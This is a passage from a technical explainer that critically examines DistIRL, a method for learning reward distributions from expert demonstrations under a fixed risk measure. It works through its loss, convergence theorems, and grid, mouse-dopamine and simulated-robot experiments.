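For each state and action, a neural network outputs the parameters of a reward distribution q(r|s,a), which can be a normal, a skew-normal or a set of quantiles. A skew-normal has a third parameter that stretches one tail, so it can represent a reward that is usually modest and occasionally very high. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing the distribution family to suit the task. A squashing function keeps the rewards within a fixed range, such as 0 to 2 in their grid experiment.

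Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of recorded states and actions from the expert.
2. In each recorded state, draw an action from the learner's policy. Draw one reward for this action and another for the expert's recorded action, and add up the discounted rewards to get sampled returns for both sides.
3. Update a critic that estimates the quantiles of the learner's return.
4. Update the policy to favour actions with a higher risk-adjusted return.
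5. Update the reward network to reduce the loss L while staying close to a prior.

The listed settings use 5,000 iterations and 200 quantiles. For each quantile level v, the critic compares its estimate with targets of the form r + γθ′, where θ′ is one of its quantile estimates for the next state and action. Its loss multiplies errors by v when the estimate is too low and by 1 − v when it is too high. At level 0.9, an estimate that is too low adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up until about 90 per cent of the targets lie below it. A smoothing rule makes the loss quadratic for small errors and linear for larger ones, so outliers have less influence.

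The reward update treats L as an energy, meaning a score that is lower for better explanations. The probability of the demonstrations D under a reward r is

p(D|r) ∝ exp(−L(π,r))

so the true payments in the example have a weight of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, against 1 for a reward with no violation. Combining this with a prior p₀ gives a posterior that is too hard to compute exactly. Wu and colleagues use variational inference, which looks for the closest distribution within a manageable family, here the one that the network can output. This leads to the objective

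min over q: average of L(π,r) under q + KL(q‖p₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. To estimate L, the algorithm sorts the sampled returns on each side and compares them in order. If the learner's returns are 0, 0, 2 and 2 and the expert's are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the differences are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Averaging their positive parts gives 0.5 again.

### Replacing the exact policy objective

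In the exact objective, the learner tries to increase the same violations that the reward search tries to remove. Apart from the entropy term, it maximises

∫ (F_π⁻¹(v) − F_E⁻¹(v)) · I(v) dv

where I(v) is 1 at quantiles where the learner does better than the expert and 0 elsewhere. Wu and colleagues consider this intractable, because I(v) depends on both return distributions, is not observable during training and jumps between 0 and 1, which prevents differentiation.

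They replace I(v) with fixed weights w(v) that are never negative and average 1. The expert's part of the integral then doesn't depend on the policy, so it drops out. The learner just maximises its own entropy plus

M(Z) = ∫ F_Z⁻¹(v) w(v) dv

This is a distortion risk measure, a weighted average of quantiles. The default is CVaR at level 0.05, which puts all the weight on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. With 200 quantiles, M is the average of the lowest ten. Another option, Wang's transform, equals the mean minus λ standard deviations when returns are normally distributed. The resulting policy is a soft policy with M in place of the average return:

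π(a|s) ∝ exp(M(Z(s,a))/σ)

The paper's formula for the CVaR weights, combined with its definition of a distortion risk measure, averages the best 5 per cent of outcomes, but the accompanying description makes clear that it should average the worst 5 per cent.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement gives a weaker form of optimality. They prove that X dominates Y if M(X) ≥ M(Y) for every distortion risk measure, and the converse was already known. A policy that was optimal for all these measures would therefore also solve the exact problem, but such a policy seldom exists. If Gamble returned 2.2 or 0, the mean would favour Gamble and CVaR would favour Steady. Any single measure also leaves out differences that affect dominance. For example, CVaR at level 0.05 is the same for a policy that always returns 1 and for one that returns 1 in its worst 5 per cent of runs and 100 in all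 the others.

Replacing the exact objective with CVaR can reverse the learner's preference. Suppose the expert takes Steady and the learner knows the true payments. The exact objective scores Gamble at 0.5 and Steady at 0, because it counts wins over the expert and ignores losses, so the learner gambles. CVaR scores Gamble at 0 and Steady at 1, so the learner is very cautious. The cautious learner is a better model of a cautious expert, but its caution comes from whoever chose the risk measure, not from anything DistIRL inferred from the demonstrations.

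### When the true reward has a positive loss

Under the true reward, the return distribution of an expert who dislikes risk need not dominate a gambler's. In the example, the true payments give a loss of 0.5 as long as the learner gambles. Cutting the payment for a win from 2 to 1 would reduce the loss to zero, so the reward update lowers that payment. The expert's caution therefore makes the gamble look less rewarding than it is.

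The loss has a similar effect on the spread of a random reward. Suppose Gamble leads to Pot, where the payment is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s. If the expert always takes Steady and the learner always takes Gamble, the loss is about 0.4s. The reward update can reduce the loss by making Pot's payments less variable, although their variability may be why the expert avoids Pot.

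The risk measure can prevent this. Under the true payments of 2 or 0, a learner that maximises CVaR at level 0.05 values Gamble lower than Steady by 1. If the entropy coefficient of 0.1 in the settings acts as the scale σ of the soft policy, this learner gambles about once in 22,000 choices. It behaves almost exactly like the expert, so the loss is almost zero and does not push the learned reward away from the truth. Wu and colleagues say that the main purpose of risk sensitivity in DistIRL is to make reward distributions learnable. The argument works only if the chosen measure resembles the expert's attitude to risk.

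A weaker ordering could remove the need for a close resemblance. Under second-order stochastic dominance, X has to be at least as good as Y only for non-decreasing utilities that are also concave, meaning that each extra unit of return is worth no more than the last. Steady dominates Gamble in this sense, so the true payments would cause no violation even if the learner gambled. But the observer would have to assume that the expert never enjoys risk.

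### Rewards that cost nothing

A constant reward gives the expert and the learner the same returns whatever they do, so its loss is zero. DistIRL's loss is never negative, so no reward can have a lower loss than a constant one. In ordinary occupancy matching, the objective is negative for any reward that gives the expert a higher expected return than the learner, so such a reward is preferred to a constant one.

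This weakens the pressure on the learner to match the expert. Without a penalty ψ, for every policy, some reward gives zero loss. The exact max-min objective then depends only on entropy, and its solution is to choose actions uniformly at random. Even a reward that favours the expert can leave a mismatch. Suppose the expert always takes Steady, and the inferred reward is 1 for Steady and 0 for Gamble. The expert's return distribution dominates any learner's, but a soft learner with σ = 1 takes Steady only 73 per cent of the time. The loss is already zero, so the reward update doesn't bring the learner any closer to the expert.

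If the learner and the expert behave identically, every reward has zero loss. The demonstrations then no longer influence the reward, and only the prior can distinguish between candidate rewards.

The prior can favour an uninformative reward. In the robot experiments, it is a standard normal for every state and action. If the network outputs this distribution everywhere, the sampled returns of both sides have the same distribution, so L is zero. The divergence from the prior is also zero. Since neither term can be negative, the network can minimise the reward objective without learning anything, whatever the expert did.

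A properly normalised likelihood would penalise such a reward. To turn exp(−L) into a probability, we have to divide it by its total over all the demonstrations the expert might have given. This total is largest for a reward that fits every possible set of demonstrations equally well. Wu and colleagues treat the total as a constant and drop it, much as Ramachandran and Amir did in their version of Bayesian IRL.

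The derivation and the algorithm also differ in what they average. The derivation assumes one unknown reward function and averages the loss over candidate functions. Suppose an episode has one step, the expert and the learner take different actions, and the two rewards are independent standard normals. The learner's reward is higher under half of the candidates, and the average loss is about 0.56, which narrowing the distributions would reduce. The algorithm instead draws a new reward each time and compares the sorted returns. With many samples, the expert's and the learner's sorted returns nearly match and the loss approaches zero, so the distributions can stay wide.

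With few samples, the algorithm behaves more like the derivation. If it drew one return for each side, the average loss would again be 0.56, and the algorithm could reduce it by giving the expert's action a higher reward. This sampling noise may partly explain why DistIRL learns an informative reward. The network's starting point, the number of iterations and the small weight on reward regularisation (0.01 in the listed settings) probably matter too.

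### Learner returns on the expert's states

Because DistIRL works offline, it can't run the learner's policy to see which states it reaches. Instead, it finds the action the learner would choose in each state the expert visited, and adds up the rewards for those actions. It uses the expert's states even when the learner's actions would have led to different ones.

Suppose the expert takes Steady and moves to Middle, but the learner would have gambled. The learner's sampled return still uses Middle as the state after Start, not High or Low, so it includes the reward for a state the learner would never have reached. If rewards depend only on the state, the sampled returns of the expert and the learner have the same distribution under every reward and every policy. The loss is then always zero, so the reward can't be learned from the demonstrations.

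The update can use only differences between rewards for actions in the same state. Here it could assign Steady a higher reward than Gamble at Start. That would fit the expert's choice but wouldn't show whether the expert likes Steady itself or wants to reach Middle.

The critic partly makes up for this in the policy update. It learns from recorded transitions, so its estimates include what happens after the actions the expert took. If the expert never took an action in a given state, the recordings contain no next state for it, and the network has to extrapolate.

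Wu and colleagues accept these limits to work from recordings alone. They point out that methods that run the learner's policy need a simulator, which may not exist for problems such as modelling a mouse in a maze. A learned transition model could replace the simulator, but the method they compare with DistIRL that uses such a model needs data beyond the demonstrations.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

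The first version of the paper left convergence to future work, but the ICML version proves three theorems. They assume a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, and reward distributions that change only slightly when the network's parameters change slightly. The theorems also require the risk measure at each step to meet three conditions: improving every outcome can't lower it, adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to it, and it can't change by more than the largest change in any outcome. CVaR and Wang's transform meet all three.

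Let φ be the parameters of the reward network, and let E_k be the largest gap, at iteration k, between the learner's risk-adjusted values and those of the best policy for the current reward. The main step in the proof is

E_k ≤ γE_{k−1} + (2L_R/(1 − γ)) · |φ_k − φ_{k−1}|

where L_R limits how fast the reward distributions can change with φ. Each iteration shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, but the reward also moves, which adds new error. If φ moves by a fixed distance d each time, the error can settle as high as 2L_R d/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this is 20,000 times L_R d, so the reward has to change slowly for the bound to be useful.

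The theorems therefore use small steps. With K iterations and steps proportional to K^(−c), for some c between 0 and 1, the average of E_k falls at a rate of

K^(−1) + K^(−c)

up to constant factors. The second theorem gives the same rate for the difference between the learner's policy and the best one, measured in log-probabilities.

The third theorem concerns the reward itself. It also assumes that the reward objective is smooth, that its gradients are bounded, and that errors in the estimated gradient shrink as the critic improves. The average squared gradient then falls at a rate of

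K^(−1) + K^(−c) + K^(c−1)

The best choice is c = ½, with which reducing the bound tenfold takes about 100 times as many iterations.

A gradient near zero means that small changes to the reward network barely reduce its objective. Wu and colleagues call convergence to a stationary point the strongest guarantee available without assuming that the reward model is convex. This guarantee doesn't mean that the reward is correct, because the theorem would hold even if training ended at the network that outputs the prior everywhere, which is already at a minimum.

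The smoothness assumption is also doubtful when the learner's and expert's return distributions nearly match. Suppose both returns are normal with the same spread. The loss is then the learner's mean return minus the expert's if that difference is positive, and 0 otherwise. Its slope with respect to the difference jumps between 0 and 1 where the means are equal, which is where we want training to end.

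### Risk at every step and risk of the total return

The theorems apply the risk measure again at every step. For CVaR, this nested version satisfies

D(s,a) = CVaR[r + γD(s′,a′)]

so the agent takes the bad tail of the next step's result, including a value that is already pessimistic about later steps. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, contrast it with static risk, the risk of the total return. The nested version is mathematically convenient because it needs only the current state, but it need not measure the bad tail of the total return. It also tends to produce policies that are hard to interpret and often too cautious.

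Wu and colleagues' proof defines the risk-adjusted value by the nested equation, but some of its lemmas use the risk of the total return instead. The two definitions agree for an average but generally differ for CVaR.

In the practical algorithm, by contrast, the critic estimates the distribution of the total return from each state, and the policy favours the action whose distribution has the best CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that choosing actions this way can produce a policy with neither the best nested CVaR nor the best CVaR of the total return.

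This example adapts theirs to DistIRL's default level of 0.05. A machine fails one time in ten, and the agent gets two tries. The agent receives 1 if either try works and 0 if both fail. In one version, it can take a guaranteed 0.5 instead of using the machine. In the other, it always makes the first try, and if that fails, it can take 0.5 instead of trying again.

| | CVaR of the total return | Nested CVaR | CVaR at the moment of choice |
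|---|---|---|---|
| Choice before the first try | Play (0.8 against 0.5) | Take 0.5 (0 against 0.5) | Play (0.8 against 0.5) |
| Choice after the first try fails | Try again (0.8 against 0.5) | Take 0.5 (0 against 0.5) | Take 0.5 (0 against 0.5) |

Both tries fail only 1 per cent of the time. The worst 5 per cent of runs are therefore one-fifth failures and four-fifths successes, which gives a CVaR of 0.8. The nested measure is calculated for each try separately. A single try fails 10 per cent of the time, so its worst 5 per cent of outcomes are all failures and its value is 0. An agent that uses CVaR when it makes each choice agrees with the total-return measure in the first problem and with the nested measure in the second.

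*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) repeats the warning for fixed risk measures in general. For DistIRL, this means the convergence theorems describe a different policy from the one the algorithm looks for. If a real expert maximises the CVaR of its total return, DistIRL's learner may also act differently from the expert, even with the right reward and risk level. The reward update may then change a correct reward to compensate.

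Existing methods for optimising the total-return version require the agent to track the reward it has accumulated. Lim and Malik update a threshold after each reward and choose the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. Their guarantee covers problems where some Markovian policy is optimal. Muni and colleagues add the running total to the state and reward the agent at each step for its progress. They prove that repeated updates converge from any bounded starting guess, whereas the updates in an earlier method could converge to a value of zero everywhere. DistIRL couldn't use either method directly because its demonstrations don't include the rewards the expert received.

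### Independent rewards

DistIRL treats the rewards for different states and actions as independent, though in many tasks they aren't. For example, if a floor is slippery one day, a robot may get lower rewards for every step it takes that day.

Over 100 steps without discounting, independent rewards with a standard deviation of 1 give a total with a standard deviation of 10. If the same luck affects every step equally, the standard deviation is 100. A network could therefore learn the correct distribution for each step and still underestimate the spread of the total tenfold. It would also underestimate how often the robot gets very low totals, which a CVaR at level 0.05 is supposed to measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores correlations in space and time, and leave joint reward distributions to future work.

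## How well has learning reward distributions worked in experiments?

Wu and colleagues tested DistIRL on a small grid, on recordings of freely moving mice and on simulated robots. They set the rewards for the grid and the robots, so they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. Nobody knows a mouse's true reward, so they compared the rewards inferred for the mice with dopamine measurements.

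### A grid with one unreliable goal

The grid has five rows and five columns. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge, and the two right-hand corners, each six moves away, give high rewards. The bottom corner's reward is reliable. The top corner's reward is drawn anew on each visit from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Wu and colleagues compare this to an animal exploring an arena with two reward ports, where the animal may avoid a port that has failed to give a reward before. They trained a risk-averse agent on these rewards and recorded ten of its runs, nine of which went to the reliable corner.

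From these ten runs, DistIRL identified both corners as rewarding and gave the top one a high variance. Bayesian IRL estimated the average rewards reasonably well, except for high values in the lower-left corner that had no basis in the true rewards. It did not recover the variance, because it doesn't model randomness in the reward itself.

It is harder to say where DistIRL's variance came from. The recordings contain no payments, so the main evidence is that the agent chose one corner nine times out of ten. Suppose the reliable corner always pays 1, the other pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of s, and the agent makes a single soft choice between them using CVaR at level 0.05. For a normal distribution, this CVaR is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. Ignoring discounting, a nine-to-one preference then requires

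2.06s/σ = log 9 ≈ 2.2

With σ = 1, this gives s ≈ 1.07, very close to the true value. But with σ = 0.1 it gives 0.11, and with σ = 1 and CVaR at level 0.5 it gives 2.75. A fixed payment 2.2 lower than the reliable one would also explain the split at σ = 1. The estimate therefore depends as much on the observer's assumptions as on the recordings.

Ten runs are also very few, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's true preference for the reliable corner is wide, from about 56 to 99.7 per cent. Even if we know that σ = 1 and the CVaR level is 0.05, the standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.9.

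The 0-to-2 range for the grid's rewards also helped, because its centre is the unreliable corner's true mean. A distribution within that range can have a standard deviation of at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if it gives rewards of 0 and 2 with equal probability. The learned distribution therefore can't match both the true variance and the true bell shape. A second grid where the top corner gave a lower, fixed reward would have been a useful control, to test whether DistIRL still learned a high variance there.

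Wu and colleagues describe their result as a reward distribution compatible with the data, given the prior, the family of distributions and the dominance loss. They don't claim that demonstrations alone determine the reward.

### Inferring dopamine from mouse behaviour

The mouse data come from Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*. They filmed 14 mice exploring an empty arena in the dark and used software to divide the movements into short recurring units called syllables, such as rearing or grooming. The median syllable lasted 0.4 seconds. At the same time, a fluorescent sensor recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in combining movements into sequences.

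Wu and colleagues used 159 sequences of syllables from this work. They treated the current syllable as one of ten states and the next syllable as one of ten actions. They gave DistIRL only the syllables, then compared its reward distribution for each pair of syllables with the dopamine recorded during that transition.

DistIRL with skew-normal rewards did best. Its average rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, higher than for a deterministic reward or for DistIRL with normal distributions. Its reward distributions were also closer to the dopamine distributions in Wasserstein distance than Bayesian IRL's were, although Wu and colleagues plot these distances without giving the numbers.

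A correlation of 0.3 means that a straight-line fit explains about 9 per cent of the variation in average dopamine. This is modest, but the dopamine signal is only loosely related to behaviour. When Markowitz and colleagues made the reverse prediction, using dopamine to predict how often mice would use each syllable, the median correlation was 0.20, against 0.04 when they shifted the dopamine recordings in time. The two correlations measure different things, but the comparison suggests that 0.3 is a respectable result.

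The claim about the whole distribution is less well supported. With ten states and ten actions, a Markovian policy has at most 90 independent probabilities. The skew-normal model has 300 parameters, since each of the 100 state-action pairs has a mean, a spread and a skew. Even unlimited demonstrations can't determine all 300, so much of the information about spread and skew has to come from the prior, the risk measure and the structure of the network.

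The prior may already have been a good guess. Markowitz and colleagues express dopamine in standard deviations from a moving average, so the whole recording has a spread of about 1. If Wu and colleagues used a standard normal prior here, as they did for the robots, a network that stayed close to it would have roughly the right spread. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the units of the reward, which behaviour doesn't determine. The correlation doesn't depend on those units, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

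It is also unclear what shape the method should have found. Wu and colleagues call the dopamine distributions left-skewed in one place and often right-skewed and multimodal in another. A skew-normal distribution can lean either way, but it has only one peak, so it can't reproduce a multimodal distribution. The choice of measurement can also affect the skew. Markowitz and colleagues summarise the dopamine for each syllable by its highest value in the first 300 milliseconds, and the maximum of a fluctuating signal tends to be right-skewed even if the signal is symmetrical.

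### Is dopamine a reward?

This comparison assumes that dopamine measures the reward the mouse is trying to obtain. Some good evidence supports this. Markowitz and colleagues found that dopamine peaks during ordinary movement were almost as large as those when mice ate unexpected chocolate. They also used light to trigger dopamine release whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. Some mice then performed that syllable more often, and continued to do so after the stimulation stopped. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a review, interprets these results as strong support for dopamine as a moment-to-moment teaching signal.

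But a teaching signal doesn't have to be a reward. Dopamine may instead report a reward-prediction error, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Markowitz and colleagues treated dopamine as a reward in their main model because that version fitted better. Some versions that used prediction errors were also consistent with their data, and they could not formally rule these out.

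We can't settle this question with IRL either, because δ differs from the reward only by potential shaping. If V is the soft value function and σ = 1, the average prediction error for a choice is log π(a|s), which we could calculate from the recordings without IRL. That makes log π(a|s) a useful baseline for the correlation of 0.3, but Wu and colleagues compare only DistIRL, Bayesian IRL and a deterministic reward.

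Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the signal might instead be an output of the motor system that promotes some movements over others, or an error signal for unexpected actions or sensations. They also discuss whether the brain might be mistaking random fluctuations for rewards. That would fit DistIRL particularly well, because DistIRL treats the reward as a new random draw on each occasion. Markowitz and colleagues consider this last explanation unlikely, because the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way over a session.

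In another pathway, the mesolimbic, dopamine may set the speed of learning. Dudlab, a neuroscience laboratory, reports that a model based on this idea predicted the effects of manipulating mesolimbic dopamine, and that those effects were inconsistent with value learning. This may not hold in the dorsolateral striatum, since dopamine seems to do different things in different regions.

Even if dopamine is a reward, its effects don't quite match DistIRL's model of an expert. After a large dopamine peak, mice used the associated syllable more over the next few minutes, so they were still learning. Their choices also became less predictable for several seconds. In DistIRL's terms, dopamine would be changing both the policy and its randomness, but the method fits one policy with a fixed entropy coefficient.

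Some of the apparent randomness may also have a cause that the model leaves out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), by Ke, Feiyang Wu and colleagues, models animals whose goals change with their location and past behaviour. For example, a mouse that has just drunk from a water port is likely to look for something else, but it may become thirsty again later. An observer who recorded only that the mouse was at the port would see a reward that varied from visit to visit, but much of that variation might be predictable from when the mouse last drank.

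### Robots with rare penalties

Wu and colleagues added random penalties to three simulated robot tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of data for offline reinforcement learning. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, has a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step where it exceeds a speed limit. Hopper and Walker2d have the same chance of losing 50 and 30 points, respectively, when they lean too far. Running too fast therefore lowers HalfCheetah's reward by an average of 7 points per step, but most of those steps carry no penalty.

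Wu and colleagues trained experts to maximise CVaR under these rewards, recorded ten runs of each and gave the recordings to DistIRL and three other offline methods. ValueDICE is an imitation method based on average returns. Offline ML-IRL combines maximum-entropy IRL with a learned transition model. These are the average returns over five repetitions for two of the robots, with the variation between repetitions:

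| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 ± 59 | 886 ± 1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 ± 281 | 346 ± 1 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 ± 78 | 260 ± 10 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 ± 231 | 192 ± 56 |
| Expert | 3,540 ± 44 | 892 ± 3 |

On Walker2d, DistIRL scored 1,526 ± 148, which was higher than every other method and the expert itself.

The differences are large, but DistIRL had the important advantage of a learner that maximised CVaR, as the experts did, while the other methods had no information about the experts' attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues say that ValueDICE did badly because it optimises average returns. Offline ML-IRL was also at a disadvantage because its transition model came from data collected under risk-neutral rewards, which didn't match the behaviour of cautious experts. Behavioural cloning makes no assumption about risk, so it is the fairest comparison.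 Wu and colleagues attribute its lower scores to overfitting the ten runs.

These scores measure how well the learned policies perform, not whether DistIRL found the right reward distributions. To check the distributions, Wu and colleagues sampled returns from the learned rewards on HalfCheetah and compared them with the expert's, using 200 runs. DistIRL's return distribution was close to the expert's at every quantile, while the Bayesian method's differed considerably, especially in the upper tail. DistIRL's errors in variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) were also low. Its estimated average returns had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones.

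This is the best evidence from the robots that the method captures more than an average. But a return adds up the rewards from many steps, and the sum of many independent rewards is close to a normal distribution whatever the shape of each reward's distribution. Different reward distributions with the same mean and variance could therefore give nearly the same distribution of returns. Directly comparing the learned and true rewards at high speed would be a stricter test. The settings keep all rewards for the robots between −10 and 10, so the network would have to represent the penalty of 70 on a compressed scale.

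### Robots with fixed rewards

Wu and colleagues also tested the ordinary versions of the same tasks, which have no random penalties:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 7,779 ± 228 | 3,411 ± 42 | 4,570 ± 305 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 11,231 ± 585 | 3,347 ± 238 | 4,201 ± 638 |
| ValueDICE | 4,935 ± 2,836 | 3,073 ± 539 | 3,191 ± 1,888 |
| Behavioural cloning | 623 ± 56 | 3,236 ± 46 | 2,822 ± 979 |
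| Expert | 12,175 ± 91 | 3,512 ± 22 | 5,384 ± 52 |

Offline ML-IRL scored clearly higher than DistIRL on HalfCheetah, but it used additional data to train its transition model. According to a footnote, DistIRL reached 11,239 ± 539 with the same amount of data, practically the same score. On Hopper and Walker2d, DistIRL scored slightly higher, but the difference was smaller than the variation between Offline ML-IRL's repetitions.

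DistIRL is therefore a competitive imitation method even when the reward isn't random. Its risk aversion probably doesn't lower its scores much on these tasks, since CVaR and the mean are nearly the same when returns barely vary. But the tasks have no reward distribution to recover, so good scores on them don't show that DistIRL can recover one.

### Which parts of the method help?

To find out which parts of DistIRL matter, Wu and colleagues replaced them one or more at a time. They used HalfCheetah with a right-skewed random reward and a risk-averse expert. The reward model was either a distribution or a single number, the critic estimated either quantiles or an average, and the loss compared either whole return distributions or means. They rescaled the scores so that the worst version gets 0 and the best gets 1:

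| Reward model | Critic | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Quantiles | Dominance | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Distribution | Average | Dominance | 0.67 ± 0.31 |
| Distribution | Average | Mean | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Distribution | Quantiles | Mean | 0.22 ± 0.02 |
| Single number | Average | Mean | 0.22 ± 0.00 |
| Single number | Quantiles | Mean | 0.00 ± 0.01 |

The choice of loss affects the score most. Switching from a loss that compares means to one based on dominance raises the score from 0.22 to 1.00 with a quantile critic and from 0.33 to 0.67 with an ordinary one. The quantile critic helps only with the dominance loss, and lowers the score when the loss compares means.

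It is harder to tell how much the reward distribution itself helps, because two of the eight possible combinations are missing: those with a single-number reward and the dominance loss. If either had scored close to 1, the benefit would have come from the loss and not from learning a reward distribution. With the mean loss, a reward distribution adds only 0.11 or 0.22. The rescaling also hides how large the differences were in points, so a policy that scored 0 could still run quite well.

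Wu and colleagues use some of these versions as stand-ins for other methods. The version that scored 0 represents RIZE, but it has only RIZE's type of reward and critic, without the adaptive penalty, so we can't infer from its score how RIZE would have done on this task. *RIZE Adaptive Regularization for Imitation Learning* reports expert-level performance for the full method on complex simulated tasks.

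### Choosing the risk measure

Wu and colleagues also varied the risk measure on HalfCheetah with random penalties. Besides CVaR, they tried value at risk (a single low quantile instead of the average below it) and Wang's transform, where positive settings are cautious and negative ones favour risk:

| Risk measure | Setting | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.05 | 3,540 ± 44 |
| CVaR | 0.5 | 3,384 ± 151 |
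| CVaR | 0.9 | 2,851 ± 690 |
| Value at risk | 0.05 | 3,539 ± 77 |
| Value at risk | 0.9 | 3,082 ± 523 |
| Wang | 0.9 | 3,439 ± 314 |
| Wang | 0.05 | 2,670 ± 731 |
| Wang | −0.5 | 1,755 ± 13 |
| Wang | −0.9 | 445 ± 2 |

Any clearly cautious CVaR setting works well. Settings close to risk neutrality lose about a fifth of the score or more and give much less consistent results. The most risk-seeking setting scores only about an eighth as much as the best one. Wu and colleagues conclude that DistIRL isn't sensitive to the exact risk measure as long as the measure doesn't differ too much from the expert's preferences.

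An observer therefore needs to know in advance whether the expert is cautious. In a lay summary, Wu and colleagues write that the method can prefer reliable actions "when the demonstrations suggest caution", but in the main experiments they fixed the risk measure before training, and they leave learning it from demonstrations to future work. They knew which settings worked because they could score each policy with the true reward, which an observer wouldn't have. They report only the policies' scores for these settings, so we can't tell how much a poor choice of risk measure distorts the learned reward distribution.

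DistIRL's score in the first row of this table is the same as the HalfCheetah expert's score in the earlier table. The earlier table lists DistIRL's own score as 3,469 ± 59, so this may be a copying error. DistIRL's two scores differ by only 2 per cent, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with the other methods.

### How many demonstrations does it need?

DistIRL also did well with fewer than ten recorded runs:

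| Number of runs | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,540 ± 44 | 886 ± 1 | 1,526 ± 148 |
| 5 | 3,441 ± 58 | 889 ± 20 | 1,291 ± 759 |
| 3 | 3,502 ± 92 | 893 ± 14 | 1,144 ± 231 |
| 1 | 3,238 ± 340 | 749 ± 113 | 1,152 ± 181 |

Training on a single run gave 91 per cent of the ten-run score on HalfCheetah, 84 per cent on Hopper and 75 per cent on Walker2d. One run provides more data than it might seem to, because a walking robot repeats similar movements many times. The scores also measure only how well the robot imitates the expert. Learning to walk from one run is much easier than learning how often a penalty occurs, particularly if a cautious expert avoids the speeds that trigger it.

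### Luck in the reward but not in the transitions

Nearly all the randomness in these experiments is in the reward. On the grid, the reward at one corner is random. In the mouse model, the action is the next syllable, which is also the next state, so transitions can't be random. The robots receive random penalties, but their simulated physics is deterministic. Zhan and colleagues added noise to the movements of similar robots, but their method models only the average effect of that noise.

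DistIRL might do worse when the risk comes from where an action leads, because it samples the learner's returns on the states the expert visited. RiskyPath, the task with the risky shortcut, would be a simple test of this.

All the results for DistIRL so far come from Wu and colleagues, whose paper was an oral presentation at ICML on 9 July 2026. As of early December, no other group seems to have published a replication or a direct comparison. The closest separate experiments, by Lazzati and Metelli, support matching whole return distributions, but they give the learner the true reward, so they don't test whether it can recover a reward distribution from behaviour.

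## Can a random reward be told apart from the expert's attitude to risk?

Suppose an expert can take a sure payment of 1 or visit Pot, where the payment varies from visit to visit, and it takes the sure payment. The observer doesn't know what Pot pays. If Pot's payments follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an expert who maximises CVaR at level 0.05 values a visit at μ − 2.06σ. One who maximises CVaR at level 0.5 values it at μ − 0.80σ. The observer might consider these possibilities:

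| What Pot pays | Expert's attitude to risk | Value of a visit | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | CVaR at level 0.05 | −1.06 | Sure payment |
| Always 0.5 | Any | 0.5 | Sure payment |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | CVaR at level 0.05 | 0.94 | Sure payment |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | CVaR at level 0.5 | 2.20 | Pot |

The expert's choice fits the first three rows equally well, although Pot's average reward is six times as high in the third row as in the second. The choice rules out the fourth row, which differs from the third only in the expert's attitude. The observer learns only that μ − cσ is at most 1, where c measures the expert's caution. A soft expert's choice frequencies could give the exact value of μ − cσ, but that is still one equation with three unknowns. DistIRL avoids the problem by fixing the risk measure in advance, so the spread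 it infers depends on that setting.

### Choices that would separate them

Suppose the observer can find out which sure payment the expert considers just as good as one visit to Pot, and which it considers just as good as four independent visits. Four visits have a mean of 4μ and a standard deviation of 2σ. For the expert in the third row, the two sure payments are 0.94 and 7.87, so

μ − cσ = 0.94

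4μ − 2cσ = 7.87

The solution is μ ≈ 3 and cσ ≈ 2.06. The observer now knows Pot's average payment, but cσ could come from a standard deviation of 1 and CVaR at level 0.05, or from a standard deviation of 2.6 and CVaR at level 0.5. Asking about nine visits or a hundred wouldn't help, because c and σ affect the value of a normally distributed return only through their product.

To find c, the observer needs a gamble with known payments and odds. One example is a ticket that pays 1 unless a one-in-a-hundred accident happens, and nothing if it does. This ticket is worth 0.80 to an expert at level 0.05 and 0.98 to one at level 0.5. Once the observer has worked out c from the ticket's value to the expert, they can work out the spread of Pot's payments. This works only if the expert treats the ticket and Pot the same way and CVaR is the right kind of risk measure for this expert.

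Existing methods mostly infer either the distribution of a random reward or the expert's attitude to risk, but not both. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work on risk-aware IRL does not infer the reward's distribution. Methods that infer an attitude to risk usually assume that each outcome has a fixed reward and that chance affects only which outcome occurs.

### Caution as pessimism about the odds

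Majumdar and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive IRL in 2017. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended it to experts who plan over several random events. Instead of assuming a particular risk measure such as CVaR, they assume only that the expert's risk measure is coherent, which means that it meets four conditions:

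- A cost that is never higher than another can't be riskier.
- Adding a sure amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk.
- Doubling a cost doubles its risk.
- Two costs together can't be riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

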